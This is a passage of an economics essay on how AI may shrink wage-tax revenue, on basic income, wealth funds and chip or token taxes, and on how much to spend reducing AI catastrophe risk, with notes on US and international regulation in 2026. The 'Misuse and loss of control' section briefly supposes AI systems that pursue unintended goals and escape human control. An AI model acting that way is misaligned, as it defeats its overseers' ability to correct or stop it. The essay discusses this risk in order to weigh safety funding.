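These figures hold only if the government collects as much tax from each new dollar of capital income as from each existing one. If the owners sheltered all the extra income from tax, the loss in the middle column would be $0.9 trillion instead of $0.4 trillion.

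In the last column the government has more money than today, but it can't keep spending the same share of GDP without borrowing more. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12%. If public services grow in line with what people want, budget deficits rise by nearly one percentage point of output. Almost all the increase comes from the shift towards capital income, which European governments tax more lightly than wages. If governments freeze services at today's level, deficits fall by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing deficits, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

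The model leaves out unemployment and extra benefits for displaced workers, so it may understate the strain. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn that many governments' AI strategies assume higher productivity will raise enough revenue to cover rising costs.

### Taxes that could replace taxes on wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes work best as machines replace people. In their model, the most a government can collect from wages is:

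maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε (epsilon) measures how much people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP at a labour share of 60%, 37% at 45%, and under 10% at 10%. The US government now collects about 11% of GDP from wages, so it could keep collecting that much until the labour share fell to about 12%, but only by raising tax rates on the people who were losing out.

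Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption. A 25% sales tax means everyone's money buys 20% less, whether it comes from a salary, dividends or an inheritance. That is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. A sales tax doesn't discourage saving the way a tax on returns does, because savers pay the same rate whenever they spend. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in 30 years, but a 40% tax on the returns leaves about $2,400.

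Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it unless the government pays some of the money back. People can avoid the tax by working for cash, shopping abroad or passing off private spending as a business cost. A consumption tax that replaced all US taxes, including state and local ones, would need a rate of about 37.5%, which would make avoidance more tempting. The very rich can put off the tax for as long as they reinvest their income.

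That last problem would get worse if a few owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, reinvested nearly everything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing AI capital directly. They compare this capital to a growing tree, from which people can harvest more now or more later. In their simplest version, the best tax is about 4% of the capital each year, and in a variant with faster growth it is 11%. These figures illustrate the trade-off, but they depend on assumptions about an economy that nobody has seen.

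For today's economy, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the ordinary return that investors need before they will build anything from the excess profit above it. A tax on only the excess falls on the owners and doesn't stop worthwhile projects. But excess profit is hard to tell from luck, because an investor who backs ten AI companies and loses everything on nine needs a huge profit on the tenth to earn even an ordinary return. Companies can also move profits by assigning their patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

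Land, by contrast, can't be moved abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it a country has. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Even a tax that took all of those earnings would raise less than a third of what the federal government collects now. Tax officials would also have to separate the value of a site from the value of the buildings on it.

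Taxes on computing power discourage companies from building data centres, or encourage them to build elsewhere. Taxes on AI use are easier to defend if they apply only to households. If a bakery is taxed on the AI that plans its deliveries, it may go back to a method that uses more fuel. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses and collect the tax when a person buys the final product, as value-added tax (VAT) does. This conclusion suits AI companies, and Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses. But the argument relies on a standard result from 1971 that doesn't concern AI.

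However, Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on AI might steer companies towards tools that help workers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that governments should start taxing AI once office workers begin to consider manual jobs, which could happen long before machines can do everything. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges researchers to prioritise taxes on tokens.

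Taxes on AI companies would raise little at first. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government. If they sold $500 billion of services a year in the United States, the tax would raise $15 billion, or about $56 for each adult.

### Cash, services or shares

While most people earn decent wages, cash benefits for people on low incomes cost much less than a basic income, which pays everyone the same amount with no conditions. Suppose a government guarantees $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 in benefits, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing. If most people earned very little, nearly everyone would qualify, and the scheme would cost almost as much as a basic income.

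Equal payments aren't enough for people with unusually high needs. A person with cancer may need $200,000 of treatment, which a public health service can cover but a basic income can't. Free services also protect people from rising prices, because the government bears the cost. But they give people less choice, and care that depends on human staff will become relatively expensive if wages rise.

Governments can also give people capital. Under a 2025 US law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 will grow to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18. That is a useful start for a young adult, but far too little to replace wages. To draw $12,000 a year at 4%, a person needs $300,000. Giving that much to every American adult would cost about $81 trillion, or two and a half times US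 GDP.

A public wealth fund keeps the shares in one place and pays citizens from the returns. If the US government put $320 billion a year, 1% of today's GDP, into a fund that earned 5%, the fund would hold about $10.6 trillion after 20 years. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each adult about $1,570. Norway's fund is far larger per person, at about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, but Norway had oil revenue to invest.

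The main difference between individual accounts and a fund is whether people can sell their holdings. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings.

### What cash trials have found

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest recent US trial of unconditional cash. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. All were aged 21–40 when they joined.

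In the results published in 2024, the larger payment reduced work significantly but was far from causing a mass withdrawal from it. Compared with the comparison group, people who received it were two percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and had about $1,500 a year less income, not counting the payments. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their partners also cut their hours. The money didn't lead to better jobs on average, although some people could be choosier about which job they took.

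Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs.

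Neither case shows what a permanent, nationwide income program would do. Participants in the trial knew the payments would stop after three years, so they had good reason to stay in their careers. The trial was also too small to affect local wages or rents, and its participants didn't pay higher taxes to fund it. Alaska's dividend is permanent and covers the whole state, but it is too small to live on, and it is funded by oil rather than taxes on residents.

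Both trials also took place where employers still wanted workers. If machines could do most jobs, a basic income that led people to work less would reduce output only slightly. The trials are therefore most informative about the effects of introducing a basic income too early, before machines can do most jobs.

### What a basic income would cost

OpenResearch's payment of $12,000 a year is below the US poverty line for a single person. The table shows the cost of paying that amount to 270 million adults and of replacing all labour income.

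| Yearly payment to each adult | Cost today | Share of today's GDP | Share of GDP once the economy has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000, adjusted only for inflation | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| $12,000, rising in line with GDP | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| $71,000, today's average labour income per adult | $19.2 trillion | 60% | 30% |

Growth makes a fixed basic income easier to pay for. If AI added ten times the internet's annual contribution, the economy would double in about 16 years instead of 35. But the payment would become cheaper as a share of GDP only because it fell behind other people's incomes. If people expect it to keep up with those incomes, growth doesn't make it any more affordable by that measure.

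The net cost is lower than the table suggests, because many people would pay back their $12,000 in higher taxes. A government would still have to raise tax rates to collect the money, and all federal revenue today is only about 17% of GDP. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) already projects federal spending of 24.4% of GDP in 2036 and revenue of 17.8%, before any new scheme.

Replacing all wages at their present level would be impossible in today's economy. It would be very hard in an economy twice as large, where the government would have to collect another 30% of GDP in taxes. In an economy five times as large, the figure would be 12%. Large growth therefore makes it possible to protect people's present standard of living, but this becomes easy only if growth goes far beyond ten times the internet's contribution.

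### Why the money might not be shared

Even a popular dividend can be insecure, as Alaska's example shows. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, and legislators now set the amount annually. In 2025 they paid $1,000, far less than the original formula would have given. Alaskans still had the vote and their oil fund, but the dividend had to compete with schools and roads for state money.

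Owners of AI companies would have similar reasons to resist higher payments, and would have more money to do it with. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. US policy has recently moved towards lighter taxes on capital. Corporate tax receipts fell by 15% in fiscal 2025, to $452 billion, partly because a new law let companies deduct more of their investment immediately, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Immediate deductions can be good policy because they leave the ordinary return on an investment untaxed. But if companies also deduct the interest on money they borrowed to invest, the tax system can subsidise the investment.

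AI is also unusually easy to move. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as intangible, mobile and built into many other services, so officials may struggle to work out where its profits arise. Governments had agreed to tax large multinationals at 15% or more wherever they operate, but in January 2026 they decided to exempt American groups from the main rules. Basing taxes on where sales are made would help, because companies can move their patents to a low-tax country such as Ireland more easily than they can change where their customers are.

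Countries without AI companies have the fewest options. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the new machines, European deficits rise even when governments freeze public services, because the profits leave Europe and the owners spend them elsewhere. Governments can still tax what their residents pay for foreign AI, but that may bring retaliation. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

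A global scheme could pay a useful amount without taking much from rich countries, but no institution has the power to collect the money. Sharing 1% of world output equally would give each person about $140 a year, which is a lot in countries where average income is below $1,000.

### Which policies would still work under full automation?

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies as AI develops from a tool into a full replacement for people. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. The income goes to whichever input is scarce.

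As long as AI is only a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks, human labor remains scarce. AI companies may earn a great deal for a time, but in the long run workers and owners of physical capital share the income. Once AI can do all the thinking, human thinking and AI software become plentiful, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital.

This is why they rate taxes on AI software, such as token taxes, as the least effective in the long run. These taxes might work well at first, but their base would shrink as AI became cheap. They rate giving everyone capital as the most effective option because it changes who owns the scarce input. A capital tax that funds a basic income can produce similar incomes, but the owners keep their capital and still have reasons to resist the tax. Taxes on consumption, land and energy also reduce inequality,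 though less reliably.

Growiec and colleagues seem to disagree with Korinek and Lockwood, who prefer consumption taxes until a late stage, mostly because the two papers measure different things. Growiec and colleagues rank policies by inequality and leave out how much a capital tax would reduce investment, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern. A government that cares about both inequality and investment could tax consumption now while building up public ownership.

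The ranking doesn't cover how large a scheme should be, and parts of it depend on how inequality is measured. Growiec and colleagues treat a basic income as having no effect on inequality before its funding is counted. But if incomes of $20,000 and $200,000 both rise by $12,000, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 6.6, while the dollar gap stays the same. Their measure can also show inequality falling in a country without AI firms when profits go abroad, even though the country is poorer.

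### Acting before ownership concentrates

A public fund that invests in AI companies before they become much more valuable would gain from the rise. It would pay for some of that gain up front, because today's share prices already include investors' hopes for AI. The better argument for such a fund is that it would act as insurance, since it would tend to do well in a future where wages and the taxes on them did badly. Acting early also avoids having to take wealth from owners who have come to rely on it and have the power to defend it.

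AI companies have made similar proposals. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy options that become more ambitious as disruption grows, from training grants to value-added taxes and national funds that own stakes in AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share of AI's gains, but it left open how much AI companies would pay in.

Some critics of the companies want firmer rules. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on robots and for large companies to give their workers at least 20% of their shares. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, would cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies have to pay before they build. But the plan depends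 on countries agreeing to the cap and monitoring each other. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, called it a fantasy of the left that people would live on government payments instead of working.

The economic case against acting early is that it could slow investment. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and investors expect it to be worth $10.5 billion. If they have to hand over a tenth of the shares, their remaining shares would be worth $9.45 billion, so they won't build it. A fund that buys shares at the market price avoids this problem, but the government has to pay for them. With a deficit of $2 trillion, it would in effect be borrowing to buy shares, which could fall in value.

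A broad fund is still the easiest early policy to defend, because it could help pay for pensions if AI changes the economy less than expected. A permanent basic income is the hardest, because it would cost 10% of GDP while most adults still earn wages. Congress could instead pass a law now that starts payments only if labour's share of national income falls below a set level. The law should subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment from national income before calculating that share, because otherwise a boom in data centres could trigger payments even if wages had not fallen.

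## How much should be spent on preventing an AI catastrophe?

Every plan for sharing AI's gains assumes that no catastrophe comes first. Jones warns that the harms could arrive before the benefits, because the weak links that slow growth also make the economy vulnerable to the loss of one essential system. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only 2%, but losing 90% of today's software would cut output by 15%, and losing 99% would cut it by two thirds. Jones gives the example of a criminal using AI that programs better than any person to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Firms would probably restore many services within days, and defenders can use AI too, but losing most software would still hurt output much more than gaining unlimited software would help.

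### Misuse and loss of control

Jones distinguishes two dangers. One is that people could misuse AI, for example to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. He thinks the world has managed nuclear weapons because so few governments have them, and doubts that it could if eight billion people were each able to launch them. The other is that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. Jones compares this to finding an alien spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth.

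The two dangers require partly different spending. AI companies can limit misuse by restricting who uses their models and for what, and governments can pay for faster vaccine development and better computer security. These measures do little against a system that escapes its developers' control. Guarding against such a system requires research into how to give AI the intended goals, detect when it has others, and shut it down.

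### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe to make a road or how clean to make the air. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. US GDP per head is about $86,000, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. Spread over two decades, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP.

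Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by going out less and working less. Jones and two co-authors had earlier calculated that avoiding a 0.44% risk from the pandemic would have been worth 28% of GDP. But the economic loss from Covid was short, and people who stayed at home could be fairly sure that it made them safer, while taxpayers can't be as sure that funding AI safety research will. The $100,000 is therefore the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and the right budget also depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

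### Adding how well the money works

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds this to the calculation. His assumption about spending amounts to:

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − q)^(total spending in years of GDP)]

*m* is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and *q* is the part of that share that spending a whole year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1%, *m* and *q* are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

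When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best amount to spend ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

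These percentages look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth paying only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.3 percentage points. But the whole risk is 1%, and the spending removes a third of it. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the paper's March 2025 version. Its equation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year. The last column below counts all ten years and changes nothing else.

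| Risk of extinction | Best yearly spending, Jones's result | With all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1%, if one future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not given | about 8% |
| 10% | not given | about 16% |

With this correction, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model therefore still supports very large spending at those levels of risk, but not at 1%.

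It also assumes that small budgets achieve very little. If spending a full year's GDP removes only half of the removable risk, spending $100 billion removes about 0.2% of it. The field spends a few billion dollars a year, so it probably has unfunded projects that would reduce risk more per dollar than that.

### Why Jones proposes $100 billion

Jones proposes spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. He says this amount is easy to justify even for people who care only about their own survival, but he told Gilson that the best amount is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion. He is cautious partly because he doesn't know what laboratories would spend $100 billion on, though more computing power for safety research is one possibility.

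A simpler calculation supports the lower figure without the model. Spending that much for ten years would cost $1 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the money would be well spent if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. That seems achievable, although there is no direct evidence of how much any safety budget would reduce the risk.

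Current spending is far lower, at about $1 billion a year by Jones's guess in September 2025. Philanthropy alone may now exceed that. The grants listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include making society more resilient to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the bulletin lists only an expected $250 million from it for AI safety this year.

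Companies' spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If about three quarters of that went to research, safety computing cost roughly $1.8 billion a year, not counting salaries. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much, the total including grants would be about $7 billion, a fourteenth of Jones's figure. This is a rough guess, since one week is a small sample and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

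### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Safety spending lowers the risk, but people would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as:

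yearly risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate

At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, so people should go ahead. At 2% it is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

Even at 1%, they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. The timing depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones would never accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and he took this as a sign that log utility doesn't describe his preferences.

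In a second version, people choose once between ordinary growth of 2% a year and AI with a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds about the same (near-log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
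| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 7.1% risk is surprisingly low for infinite wealth. On the scale Jones uses for that row, Americans already have six units of well-being and no amount of wealth can take them above seven. After discounting, ordinary growth would bring them half of the last unit anyway. AI therefore adds only half a unit out of seven, which justifies a risk of about 7%.

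Longer lives change the answer because people then weigh the lives at risk against added years of life rather than extra consumption. Putting more weight on the future makes this effect extreme. In the middle row, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is then 3% without longer lives and 91% with them. Because the result varies so much, the model is a poor basis for choosing a number, but it clearly shows what the choice depends on.

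The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause for safety work and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. On Jones's figures, AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, so each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. Leaving lost consumption aside, a year's pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

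### How reliable are these calculations?

The probability of extinction is the least certain input. Researchers who build AI know the technology, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that even at estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, people would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But that figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, which no safety programme can promise. The 0.03-point test is more useful because it only requires a judgement about whether $1 trillion would reduce the risk by a small amount.

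Spending might make no difference, or might even backfire if safety research also helps companies build more capable systems. That is a good reason to increase budgets in stages and stop projects that fail, but a weaker reason to stay at $7 billion, because funders learn what works partly by paying for attempts. Some economists argue for speed instead. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster technological progress lowers total risk by bringing safety sooner. This would happen only if safety methods advanced along with capabilities, so the argument for speed also supports funding safety research.

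The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, and people can't pay proportionally more to avoid large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a one-in-100 risk. That would make Jones's figures too high. On the other hand, he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild and no future generations would be born.

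In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on counting future generations in full, because doing so would justify almost any sacrifice today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Why companies spend too little

Companies pay the full cost of safety but receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The precaution is worth $340 billion to Americans, but it protects only $100 million of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, so the company's shareholders would rather not pay for it.

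Competition makes this worse. Each laboratory's leaders may reason that rivals will continue anyway and that the world is safer with a careful company in front. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since all of them might prefer to slow down together. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

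### Remedies

Jones favours a tax on AI chips, with the revenue going to safety research. He suggests a tax of perhaps ten times the chip's price, because a 10% tax would hardly slow anyone down. Compliance would be fairly easy to check because few companies make advanced chips, but a tax that high would also hold back harmless uses of AI, including medical research.

The source of the computing power used for safety research matters as much as the amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, safety research and work on more capable AI. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. These percentages depend on assumed risks, but early spending helps more generally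 because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. If capability research uses more than about 64% of a laboratory's computing, customers lose less when that research is cut than when their service is cut. At one leading laboratory, at least 73% of computing costs were for purposes other than serving paying customers, so a charge on developing new models may be better than a charge on using them.

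Liability makes a company pay for the damage its AI does. It works well for harms such as a cyberattack on a hospital, but poorly for the worst cases, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and no one could sue after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would put a price on smaller risks in advance, but insurers have no data on AI catastrophes and could not cover one that hit all their customers at once.

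Audits and licensing don't depend on paying for harm afterwards. Auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules, while a licensing authority can stop a model before release. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Outside evaluators can embarrass the company that invited them, but they can't overrule its decisions as a regulator can.

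Companies could also agree to limit the pace of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies could exceed these limits only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Such an agreement needs a better measure, and it will fail if one strong competitor stays out.

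### US measures in December 2026

The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start before those standards exist. The government's Super Intelligence Force has also commissioned a report on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and begun setting up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

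The three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The newsletter Transformer compared the proposals in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
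| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act does the most to make companies bear the risks they create, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months.

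### International efforts

The European Union has a non-binding code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies report serious incidents to its AI Office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. China's planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

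People who oppose slowing down often say that China would race ahead. Jones replies that China's leaders don't want to die either, so the two governments could negotiate as the nuclear powers did. Both would tax chips heavily and let outside inspectors check laboratories. Chips are easier to count than lines of code, which makes such a deal more realistic than a ban on dangerous research. But inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and the deal would do nothing about capable models that people had already downloaded.
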